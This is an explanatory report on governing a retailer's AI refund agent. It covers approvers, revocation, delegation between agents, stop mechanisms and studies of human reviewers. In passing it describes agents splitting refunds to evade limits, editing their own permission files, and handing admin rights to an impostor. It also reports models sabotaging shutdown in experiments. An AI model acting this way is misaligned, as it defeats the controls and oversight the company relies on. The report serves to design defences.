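At the retailer, the refund capability could lapse while the agent kept reading orders and drafting replies. Employees would then issue refunds by hand, which would take ten hours of staff time a day by the earlier estimate. That would be expensive, but the retailer could manage it in February much more easily than in the week after Christmas. The retailer could set the expiry for a quiet weekday, send the warning to a second person as well as the sponsor, and check beforehand whether employees can take over the work.

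Suspending an approval after an update raises the same problem, particularly when the update fixes a security flaw. If the retailer runs its own copy of the tool, it may be able to keep using the approved version for a day while somebody reviews the new one. If the supplier runs the tool, the old version may already be gone, and the retailer has to either use the new version unreviewed or stop using the tool.

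## Who should approve a high-risk capability, and who may withdraw it

Somebody at the retailer has to decide whether the refund agent keeps running when a supplier replaces a tool overnight, and whether to renew the refund capability when it expires. Ideally, whoever makes these decisions would understand what could go wrong, have nothing to gain from approving, be accountable for the result, and decide quickly enough to be useful.

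FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US federal agencies, warns that human involvement achieves little if the reviewer lacks knowledge, time or the organisation's backing when challenging the system. An organisation choosing an approver therefore has to consider what knowledge, time and support that person will have.

### Eight possible approvers

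The table rates eight candidates for the refund request. The ratings are judgements about a company like the retailer, not measurements.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Strong on the agent's faults, weak on refunds | Low | Low | Hours |
| Deployment owner | Strong on refunds and customers | Low | High | Hours |
| Security team | Strong on attacks, weak on refunds | Fairly high | Shared | Days |
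| Risk owner | Strong on losses, variable on refunds | High, if outside customer service | High | Days |
| Committee | Broad | Mixed | Low | Weeks |
| Senior executive or board | Broad but thin | Mixed | High | Weeks |
| Outside assessor | Strong on similar systems, weak on this company | Fairly high | Limited by contract | Weeks |
| Affected customer | Strong on one case | None when claiming a refund | Bears some losses | Minutes |

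The developer knows most about how the agent fails. An engineer may have seen it misread photographs of receipts, a fault nobody else would think to ask about. But she has spent months on the agent and wants people to use it, and she may not know how much a series of mistaken refunds would cost. The World Economic Forum has developers document an agent's known limitations and leaves the approval to others. This uses the developers' knowledge without relying on their judgment of the risk.

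The deployment owner, here the customer-service manager, has a strong claim to approve the agent because she understands refunds and will have to deal with the angry customers. If somebody else approves it, she can blame them when it fails. But she also gains from approving it. Suppose the agent saves her department ten hours of work a day at $25 an hour, and causes $400 a day in wrongful refunds that come out of the company's general accounts. Her budget improves by $250 a day while the company loses $150 overall. The retailer could correct this incentive without adding an approver by charging wrongful refunds to her budget, but this would only work for losses that somebody detects.

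A security team can judge whether a customer's message could push the agent past its limits and whether the payment software would stop the agent, but not whether $500 is a sensible amount to pay on a doubtful claim. The team also gets blamed for break-ins but not for slow refunds, so it may refuse approval too often. It would be better to let the team block a capability that lacks technical controls than to give it the final decision.

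The head of finance, as risk owner, has no target that depends on the agent. But he may not understand refund claims, and if he relies on the manager to explain them, he loses much of his independence. A risk analyst in the same role, two grades below the manager, could notice the problem and still sign because of what *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, calls the "authority gradient". This aviation term refers to differences in rank or experience large enough to stop people voicing concerns. The risk owner therefore needs enough seniority to refuse, and should probably read fifty old claims before deciding.

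A committee lets fraud, legal and customer-service specialists share what they know about an agent. The lawyer may learn, for example, that it promises refunds the company doesn't owe. But a committee also makes it easy to lose track of who decided. If five people approve the agent and it fails, each can say that another member was supposed to check the part that went wrong. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for controlling agents, calls for an identifiable person to authorise every high-risk decision. A committee can meet that requirement if it advises and one named member signs the approval.

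Senior executives can accept a loss that would hurt the whole company, and they can overrule a department that wants its agent too much. Some binding rules reserve decisions for particular ranks for this reason. But a chief executive will usually see only a one-page summary, and in a company with 400 agents, approvals would soon take up her whole week. She would do better to set limits, such as the most any agent may pay out in a day, and leave decisions about individual agents to people who can read the evidence.

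An outside assessor may have seen the same agent fail at other companies and has no colleagues at this one to please. But the company pays the assessor and can hire a more agreeable one next year. An assessor also can't accept a risk on the company's behalf, so the company still needs an approver, who can use the assessor's report as evidence.

The last possible approver is the person whose money or data is at stake. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero want agents to get users' explicit confirmation before irreversible or high-consequence actions, and users to be able to withdraw consent at any time, subject to the terms they agreed to. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly requires fresh approval from the owner for payments, deletions and changes to permissions. This works well when an agent is about to change a customer's payment details, because the customer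 knows whether she asked for the change. Her approval is no safeguard for refunds, because she would receive money that belongs to the retailer.

For the refund capability, the strongest pair is probably the deployment owner, who makes the request and answers for the agent's work, and a risk owner from outside her department, who can refuse. The developer and security team would supply evidence, and executives would set the ceiling. This arrangement fails if the risk owner can't refuse in practice. Tomašev and colleagues use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human expert who has no meaningful control and is there to take the blame.

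### Limits on what an approver may grant

Even a good approver's power should have limits, and most proposals start by separating the person who requests approval from the person who grants it. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system for controlling which documents AI agents may rely on. In its stricter mode, nobody can publish a version they wrote, even if they have a reviewer's rank. The software enforces this rule where it changes the document's status, so tampering with the approval screen doesn't bypass it.

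The same rule would stop the customer-service manager from approving a line she had added to the manifest. She could get round it by asking a team leader to submit the request and then approving it herself. The retailer should therefore also bar anyone whose targets depend on the request from approving it. In a shop with five employees, that might exclude everyone, and the owner might have to ask the shop's accountant to approve it.

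As IMDA recommends, approvers also shouldn't grant more authority than they hold. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this limit to a customer-support agent much like the retailer's. When the agent acts for an employee, it must not have more authority than she does. The same example shows how the agent could get around a refund limit by issuing several smaller credits or changing an entitlement that is worth money. It could split a $1,500 claim into three $500 credits, none of which needs approval. The retailer can prevent this by applying the limit to the total value of everything the agent gives on one order.

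An agent may not widen its own manifest either. This is hard to enforce because an agent that can edit files may be able to edit the one that contains its permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system in which agents help scientists run computing jobs. The agents can edit files in the user's project freely but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. The developers added this rule after trying the system out, because without it an agent could change its own permission settings.

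Approval must also happen somewhere the agent can't reach. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, has people approve high-risk changes through a separate administrative channel, where the agent's own login must not be enough to approve anything. Instructions to the agent can't replace this approval. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that giving an agent a role doesn't raise the limit on its authority. Telling the refund agent that it is the head of finance may change how it writes, but the payment software should still reject a $5,000 refund.

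These limits all assume that the approver knows what the request covers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* criticises prompts that show only "allow this action?", because the approver can't see what authority they are delegating. It recommends showing the operation, its details, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the scope of the permission. For a large refund, the approver would see the amount, the order, the destination account and the customer's message, which might contain the instruction that led the agent to make the request.

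### Authority passed from one agent to another

The refund agent may hand part of its work to a second agent, which may hand part of that to a third. The person who approved the first agent may never have heard of the third. Tomašev and colleagues propose that permissions shrink at every step, which they call privilege attenuation. Each agent would pass on only the permissions the next task needs, so the third agent's permissions would be a subset of the second's, which would be a subset of the first's.

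Suppose a refund agent may read orders, write to customers and pay up to $500. A customer is owed $180 for a broken lamp, so the refund agent gives a payment agent permission to pay that amount on that order within ten minutes. The payment agent asks a third agent whether the customer's card is still valid, and gives it permission to read only that fact. An attacker who took over the third agent would learn the status of one card and couldn't pay anyone.

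Narrowing permissions at each delegation doesn't by itself limit total spending. If the refund agent gave ten payment agents permission to pay $500 each, together they could pay $5,000 without any of them exceeding its limit. To cap the total, the retailer would need one budget that all ten draw on.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest "meta-permissions", which control which permissions an agent may pass on to other agents. For example, an agent may be good at settling refund claims but poor at judging whether another agent can be trusted with them. It could keep the power to pay refunds but not to delegate that power, or it could ask an outside verifier to check and approve each delegation.

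A person can't realistically audit every agent in a long chain. The proposal therefore uses a "liability firebreak", a point set in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a human for fresh authority. An agent has no money and no legal status, so the first option only makes sense if a company takes on the liability. A payment supplier could agree by contract to cover its agents' mistakes, while the refund agent inside the retailer would have to stop and ask.

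This whole design rests on reasoning, with no reported tests. The case for shrinking permissions is still strong, because doing so follows from the principle of least privilege and limits the damage from an attack even when nobody has noticed it.

### Why more people should be able to stop an agent than restart it

Stopping the refund agent for an hour costs $25, because employees would need an hour of staff time to settle its roughly 30 claims by hand. Suppose a fault would lose the retailer $2,000 an hour. Stopping the agent is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above $25/$2,000, or 1.25%, so an employee should stop it even when fairly sure that nothing is wrong.

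She also needs very little knowledge to stop the agent, because a run of identical claims looks odd to anyone. Whoever restarts it has to find out why the claims were identical, whether somebody has fixed the cause, and whether the agent can be fooled the same way again. A mistaken restart brings back the $2,000 loss, while another hour of checking costs $25. Many employees should therefore be able to stop the agent, but only a few should be able to restart it.

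The threshold is higher when stopping is expensive. If an hour without the agent in Christmas week costs $500 in overtime and lost customers, it rises to 25%. In other settings, an abrupt stop is dangerous. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares an escalator, which anyone may stop, with a chemical plant, where cutting the power can cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. US federal rules assign emergency shutdowns of such plants to qualified operators. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to give the qualified operator in charge the authority to order one.

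The refund agent is more like the escalator, while an agent that controls a warehouse's refrigeration is more like the chemical plant. A company might copy California's rule for the refrigeration agent if someone qualified is always on duty to hear the recommendation.

People may not use a stop button even when they have one. Perez describes a man who became trapped in a Boston-area escalator in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are too few to prove that the campaign worked. Even trained professionals hesitate. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require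 them to. The retailer should rehearse stopping the agent and shouldn't punish employees for honest false alarms.

Wrongful stops do harm, and some people will trigger them deliberately. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. The retailer has an easier problem because it can record which employee pressed the button, but it does need to check that the person is an employee. Perez reports that one agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

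For this reason the stop should go to the payment software and not to the agent. The agent might also ignore an instruction to stop, but disabling its login prevents it from paying refunds whether or not it complies. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. The experiments were artificial, and in a test built from ordinary situations, resistance to shutdown was among the least common problems.

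Revocation also has to apply to the other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats revocation like ending a human agent's authority to act for a client, and proposes that revoking one permission should cancel every credential derived from it. Otherwise, the retailer could switch off the refund agent while the payment agent kept making payments.

Perez also analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Economic harms where a stop was possible but absent mostly lacked the authority to use it, while cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means. Two language models classified the incidents, so the details deserve some caution, but a refund agent could plausibly have either problem.

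### Half-finished work

An agent stopped at noon may have promised refunds that it hasn't sent, and sent others that the bank hasn't settled. Machine designers distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing a machine to a controlled halt first. The retailer could bring the agent to a controlled halt by blocking new refunds immediately but still letting it read orders, so that it can list what it was doing.

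Employees would then sort that list by how far each refund had got. They could hold the ones the agent hadn't sent, and ask the payment company to cancel doubtful ones that hadn't settled. If the money had already gone, they could only decide whether to ask for it back. Somebody would also have to write to customers the agent had promised a refund, since the promise may bind the company even if the agent was wrong to make it.

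The main danger in restarting the agent is paying a customer twice. If an employee settles a claim by hand on Saturday and the agent resumes its old queue on Monday, the customer gets two refunds. The safest rule is to cancel the queue and make the agent start each claim again, checking the order's refund history first. Approvals given before the stop should lapse too, because the people who gave them may have relied on whatever went wrong. *OpenPort Protocol* has a similar safeguard, in which the software cancels a request once somebody rejects it, and the agent can't revive it later.

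### When the operations and risk sides disagree

Suppose the operations owner thinks the identical claims came from a faulty batch of lamps and wants the agent back in service before the weekend, but the head of finance suspects fraud. The World Economic Forum wants organisations to practise their agreed procedure for such disputes, but it doesn't settle whose view should prevail.

While they disagree, the refund capability should stay off, because a mistaken restart would do more harm than an hour's delay. That default gives the head of finance a lot of power, since he can keep the capability off by doing nothing. A deadline would limit that power. If the two can't agree by the end of the next working day, the decision could go to an executive who manages both departments, and the two would each have to give their reasons in writing. The deadline should force a decision, but it should never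 restart the agent automatically.

Switching an agent off may be the wrong default when stopping it is dangerous. The two owners of the refrigeration agent should agree beforehand on a safe state, such as holding the current temperature, and keep the agent in that state until they settle their dispute.

They may also compromise by restoring the agent gradually. The head of finance might let it issue refunds of up to $50 for a week while his staff investigate the larger claims. Existing rules offer little help with this. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none gives a complete account of when operation may resume.

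### The refund decision at three amounts

The following table is an example, and another company could reasonably choose different people and amounts. The customer-service manager, as deployment owner, makes every request, so she never approves one. The $50,000 case is a single batch that refunds 1,000 customers $50 each for a recalled kettle.

| | Up to $50 a refund | Up to $500 a refund | A $50,000 batch |
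|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Pay alone, up to $5,000 a day | Pay alone, up to $20,000 a day | Prepare the list of payments only |
| Approver | A finance manager, by standing approval | The head of finance, by standing approval | The head of finance, for each batch |
| Second reviewer | None, but finance checks a sample each week | A fraud specialist from the security team | The operations director, who checks the list against sales records |
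| Revoker | Any customer-service or finance employee, or the payment software | The same people and software | The same people, until the bank sends the money |
| Restorer | The finance manager, once someone has explained the cause | The head of finance and the fraud specialist, starting at $50 | Nobody; the two approvers must approve a new batch |

A batch of 1,000 refunds needs closer review than a single $50 refund, because one wrong list would pay 1,000 people in error. To stop the agent from avoiding that review by issuing the refunds separately, the payment software would count repeated refunds for the same product towards a batch.

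The daily totals in the second column provide much of the protection against a faulty agent. At one refund every ten seconds, such an agent would reach the $20,000 total in under seven minutes, probably before any employee noticed. The revoker's job is to stop the agent from doing the same thing the next day.

Software can enforce most of these rules. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which each check returns a decision and obligations, such as notifying someone or getting a human's approval. They work for the company SuperAgentX AI, so an independent test would be more convincing than their own account.

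A part-time employee who sees a run of identical claims late on a Saturday can therefore switch off the agent's refunds without calling anyone. Customers who claim on Sunday will wait or deal with an employee, and on Monday the head of finance and the fraud specialist will decide whether the agent may issue refunds again.

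## Experiments on reviewers working alone and in pairs

The retailer's plan for refunds of up to $500 relies on a fraud specialist to catch what the head of finance misses. Psychologists have tested similar arrangements since the 1990s, mostly with students at simulated control panels. The second person caught a great deal in some experiments and almost nothing in others.

### Two people watching one automated system

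In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether two people resist automation bias better than one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. In the experiment, 144 students flew a simple simulated aircraft, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. A program prompted them to respond to gauges and map positions. It gave no prompt for six events that needed a response, and it gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. The students knew that the program could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

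On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither number differed significantly between pairs and individuals. Adding the word "verify" to each instruction didn't help either. Training that explained these two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions crews followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

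With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a small benefit, such as half an error fewer in six. But it was large enough to detect the benefit of an independent second monitor, who would have cut missed events by more than half. The second student, however, was not a full-time monitor, because co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Only the pilot could press the buttons.

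In a companion experiment with 80 students, Skitka compared people who had the program with people who had only the gauges and map. The program improved performance overall because it was usually right. But of the six events it failed to announce, people with the program missed 2.44 on average, while those without it missed 0.18.

Neither experiment shows whether people watched less closely when they had a partner. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured this by counting checks. Its 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant and could click to see the data behind each of 144 automated decisions. People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average. People who believed a partner was monitoring the same decisions checked about 85. If a decision counts as checked when either partner looked at it, the pairs checked 125, which wasn't significantly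 more than one person alone.

The pairs lost their advantage mainly because each person checked less, not because partners checked the same decisions. Two people who each picked 85 decisions at random would together cover about 120, and the real pairs covered slightly more. If both had checked as often as people did alone, they would have covered about 137. The automation never failed in this experiment, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

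In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) ran two experiments in which the automation did fail. Participants who expected only their team's result to count found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. Participants who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than one person did. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced the loss of effort in pairs.

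The retailer could easily copy this. Its payment software could record which reviewer approved each bad refund, and the retailer could tell both reviewers that each will see their own results.

### Checking after somebody else

In these experiments, both people watched at the same time, whereas a refund reviewer usually starts after the agent has made its recommendation, and perhaps after a colleague has agreed with it.

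In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. One group worked alone. The other received pictures that a robot arm appeared to have already inspected and marked, although the researchers had prepared the marks in advance. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, while people following the robot found 3.30.

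The second group seemed to try as hard as the others. They uncovered as much of each picture, spent as long on it, and rated their effort as highly. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people in this group looked at the defects without properly taking them in. If so, a retailer that checked only how long its employees spent on each claim wouldn't notice the problem.

The robot was still useful because it marked 91 of the 96 defects, whereas people working alone found about 80%. But the reviewer's job was to find the other five, and the miss rate on those rose from about 15% to 34%. Five defects and 42 students are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely. The first checker was also a machine, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat a human colleague's marks.

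In the first experiment in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), 60 people searched simulated breast X-rays for an occasional letter E hidden among Fs and visual noise. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second member of a team. The second inspectors couldn't see the first inspectors' marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two independent people of the same ability. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3 per 320 pictures compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

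Having a partner didn't seem to make anyone in this experiment try less hard. The design favoured the pairs, though, because the two inspectors' computers weren't really connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards, counting a target as found if either had marked it. A real second reviewer might find a problem and then let a colleague talk him out of it.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks. They spent significantly less time on each picture, but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone. The second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms than the first.

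The first checker's reliability also seems to matter. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people checked a document after somebody else. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first person had been highly reliable, but not when that person had been less reliable. This suggests that people supervising an agent will check its work less carefully as it improves.

### Nurses and programmers

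Evidence from trained professionals is scarcer. Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, asked 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to treat a simulated patient. They randomly assigned the pairs to single or double checks and planted two errors. With a double check, 100% noticed the wrong vial of medicine, compared with 54% with a single check. For a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, the figures were 33% and 9%.

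The vial result is the best evidence here that a second professional can help, although the sample was small and the improvement for the dose could be due to chance. Even with a double check, two-thirds missed the wrong dose. In some cases, the second nurse dissuaded the first from acting on an error.

Anyone who reads the label can see the vial error, but finding the dose error requires redoing the calculation. The refund manifest could contain similar errors. A second reviewer who compares the manifest with the request should notice a mistyped limit, but is less likely to notice that $500 is itself too high, because that requires working out how much the company could lose.

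All the nurses Douglass and colleagues assigned to double-check did so, but this doesn't always happen. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, staff completed a median of only one of the seven steps in a double check. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double-checking medicines lowers error rates. Most of the studies it compared did not define or investigate how closely nurses followed an independent checking procedure.

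Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested larger groups in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large Scale Software Development*. Professional developers inspected code for a product they were building, and the researchers randomly varied the number of reviewers on each team (one, two or four) and the number of teams (one or two). Four reviewers didn't find significantly more defects than two, and some arrangements with two teams took much longer. The experiment was more realistic than most of the others because it took place during real work, but the reviewers came from a pool of only 11 developers. The result gives the retailer little reason to ask four people to sign a manifest.

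### Replacing most second readings with an AI

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every set of X-rays. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to this usual practice or to reading supported by an AI system. The AI scored each set of X-rays for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the sets scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

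In 2025, the researchers reported that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two radiologists. It also reduced the number of readings by 44%. But finding more cancers isn't better if the additional ones would never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was how many cancers appeared between screenings.

The researchers published that result in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Over two years, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, though the lower rate could be due to chance. Screening detected 81% of the cancers in the AI group and 74% in the other. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

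MASAI tested one radiologist working with an AI that also decided which cases needed a second radiologist, so it doesn't show that one radiologist alone is as good as two. The retailer could use a similar rule to send only its riskiest refunds to two employees. But the rule might not work as well there, because screening images are an easier case than an agent's permissions in several ways.

The MASAI researchers could find out which women had cancer by following them for two years, whereas a retailer may never learn that a refund it paid was fraudulent. Screening also involves much the same question for every woman, so an AI can learn from a huge number of earlier images with known answers. But a manifest may be the only one of its kind, and the right decision about it depends on the company's other controls and how much loss it can bear.

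Unlike tumours, dishonest customers also study the screening process to find its weaknesses, and they may learn to write claims that score 9. Finally, the AI in MASAI examined images it had no part in making, whereas a second copy of the refund agent would probably miss the same things as the first.

### People approving an agent's actions

Most experiments on agents so far have tested one reviewer with different tools. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's request and 7 went beyond it, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

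Yan compared three ways of deciding whether an agent could take an action. Some participants approved or refused each action themselves. Others had an AI model that allowed some actions and passed the rest to them. A third group set rules in advance for four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. For each category, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it. The results below are for the 113 people in the final analysis.

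| | Approve every action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set rules in advance blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action. The 14.5-point difference from automated review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

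Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Only 15 unrequested actions went ahead automatically because a rule allowed them. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked every unrequested action without blocking any necessary ones, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

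The 54% figure understates the accuracy of the automated review. The model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so a better model couldn't have caught more of them. It also passed along three necessary actions. The participants then approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

Approving an unrequested action wasn't always a mistake. Of the people who reviewed each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might welcome. Participants were deciding what they wanted for themselves, whereas an employee who reviews refunds has to apply the retailer's policy. No real money or data was at risk. Yan also recruited extra people only for the rules group, but found a similar result among the participants randomly assigned from the start.

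The rules in this experiment resemble standing approvals, but a company would write much narrower ones, such as "pay up to $500 on an order that has had no refund" instead of "ask before spending money". The experiment is therefore a poor guide to whether a careful manifest would work, but it does show that a manifest full of conditional permissions may provide little protection if the person handling the requests approves most of them. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so asking the retailer's employees whether they feel in control wouldn't reveal this problem.

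An agent may ask to send a file to an approved recipient after filling it with data that the user said must stay private. The request looks harmless on its own. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of displaying such requests to reviewers. They split 80 volunteers evenly among the four displays, and each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

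| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The summary seemed to help further, but its advantage over the full log was small enough to be due to chance. The summary had no apparent benefit when the danger depended on how several steps were linked. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such requests with either display.

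These figures give a rough estimate for two reviewers who each see only the short description and must both approve. At best, if their mistakes were independent, they would approve 30% of unsafe requests and 84% of safe ones, using about 33 seconds of staff time between them. One person with the summary took the same time and did slightly better on both measures. A company with poor approval screens should probably improve them before hiring more reviewers.

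The volunteers were unpaid and had reason to expect trouble, since half the requests were unsafe. Employees who see one bad refund in every 30 may become less alert. The summaries were also correct, whereas a real system has to generate them from the information it has. In a separate test, the software that Hossain and colleagues built to generate them detected 89% of 120 violations, so a reviewer who relied on it would sometimes see a reassuring summary of a dangerous action.

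Hossain and colleagues also describe several other studies from 2026. In one, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a display that helped people find errors in an agent's work faster also gave them false confidence. In another, Li and colleagues found that people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them. The timing of review may also matter. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 48 participants in a study by Zhou and colleagues preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end. What people prefer may differ from what helps them catch errors.

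### Why the results conflict

Second reviewers did best when they searched for problems themselves. The inspectors of the simulated X-rays were given no answer to check, and pairs found far more than individuals. Students who could follow a usually reliable program or robot were worse at finding what it had missed, and adding a second student didn't significantly help in the aircraft experiment.

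The chemical-plant monitors couldn't see each other's checks and still did less when they had a partner, so hiding the first answer can't be the whole explanation. They were also doing two other jobs and watching a system that was almost always right, so another check may have seemed pointless. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard with a partner as they did alone. No experiment has varied all of these conditions together, so we can't say which matters most.

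How much a second reviewer helps also depends on the kind of error. A second look helps with things a careful person sometimes overlooks, such as a letter in a noisy picture or the wrong label on a vial, but it helps less when neither person has done the calculation or seen the relevant history. This would explain why a second nurse was more useful for the vial than for the dose, and why a better display helped the people reviewing agents.

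Yan's participants, by contrast, could read exactly what the agent wanted to do, and many were happy to allow it. A second reviewer with the same preferences might also have approved the lounge pass, but one whose job was to enforce the user's original request might have refused it, even if they were no better at spotting errors.

An employee who reviews the agent's refunds is in much the same position as the students who followed the robot. The agent is usually right, its answer is already on the screen, and bad claims are rare. A second reviewer may add little unless the retailer hides the agent's recommendation or gives both employees feedback on planted claims. Approving the manifest is a slower and rarer task, closer to the nurses' dose calculation. The fraud specialist will probably be most useful there if he estimates the possible losses himself before reading the head of finance's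 figures.

That last suggestion is an inference from other kinds of work. None of these experiments had two people review an agent's manifest, and there seems to be no published trial that did. A useful trial would give reviewers manifests with planted faults and compare a single reviewer, two reviewers who share a test report, and two who gather evidence separately. If one reviewer missed 20% of the faults and a pair missed 12%, researchers would need about 330 faulty manifests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies approve that many agents, but a firm that sells permission software could recruit experienced managers and give them invented manifests to review.

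## What working systems and the people who run them show

Records of working systems cover far more decisions than experiments do, and the people making those decisions have real work to finish. But the records rarely show which requests were bad, whereas researchers running an experiment can plant a bad request and count how many people refuse it. The most detailed records come from software development, where agents are already common.

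### Approving 97% of requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission first. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

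An approval rate this high could come from either careless or careful users. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them are bad. A careful user refuses all 20, along with ten good ones by mistake. A careless user refuses 30 at random, and on average fewer than one of those is bad. Both users approve 97% of the requests. Anthropic concedes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so we can't infer from the rate alone which kind of user is more common.

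The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Refusals fell by more than half, perhaps because users had grown tired of the requests, because the agent had got better at proposing sensible commands, or because different people were using it.

Tests with planted requests are better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to justify letting software approve most actions by default, which is a good reason for someone independent to repeat the test.

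Users seem to think harder about larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they are good at spotting dangerous ones, because a user may reject a plan just to have the work done differently. The retailer's employees might give more thought to a proposed policy on refunds for a recalled kettle than to the 200th refund under it.

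Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Among those where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% where software approved the actions. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own approval mode. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so flagging more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other would make the percentages differ even if the two modes were equally safe.

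Many actions never trigger an approval request. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. About 5% of users allowed any command. Another 43% had approved an interpreter, such as the program that runs Python code, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

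These rules are standing approvals that users grant to themselves, and they can allow much more than they appear to. An agent with the one-line permission "may run Python" can use a Python program to delete files or send data to a stranger. A reviewer has to ask what the agent could do with the permission.

The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic does not report how many users later deleted a rule. An organisation's administrators can limit the practice by choosing the mode in which everyone's sessions start.

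### From approving to watching

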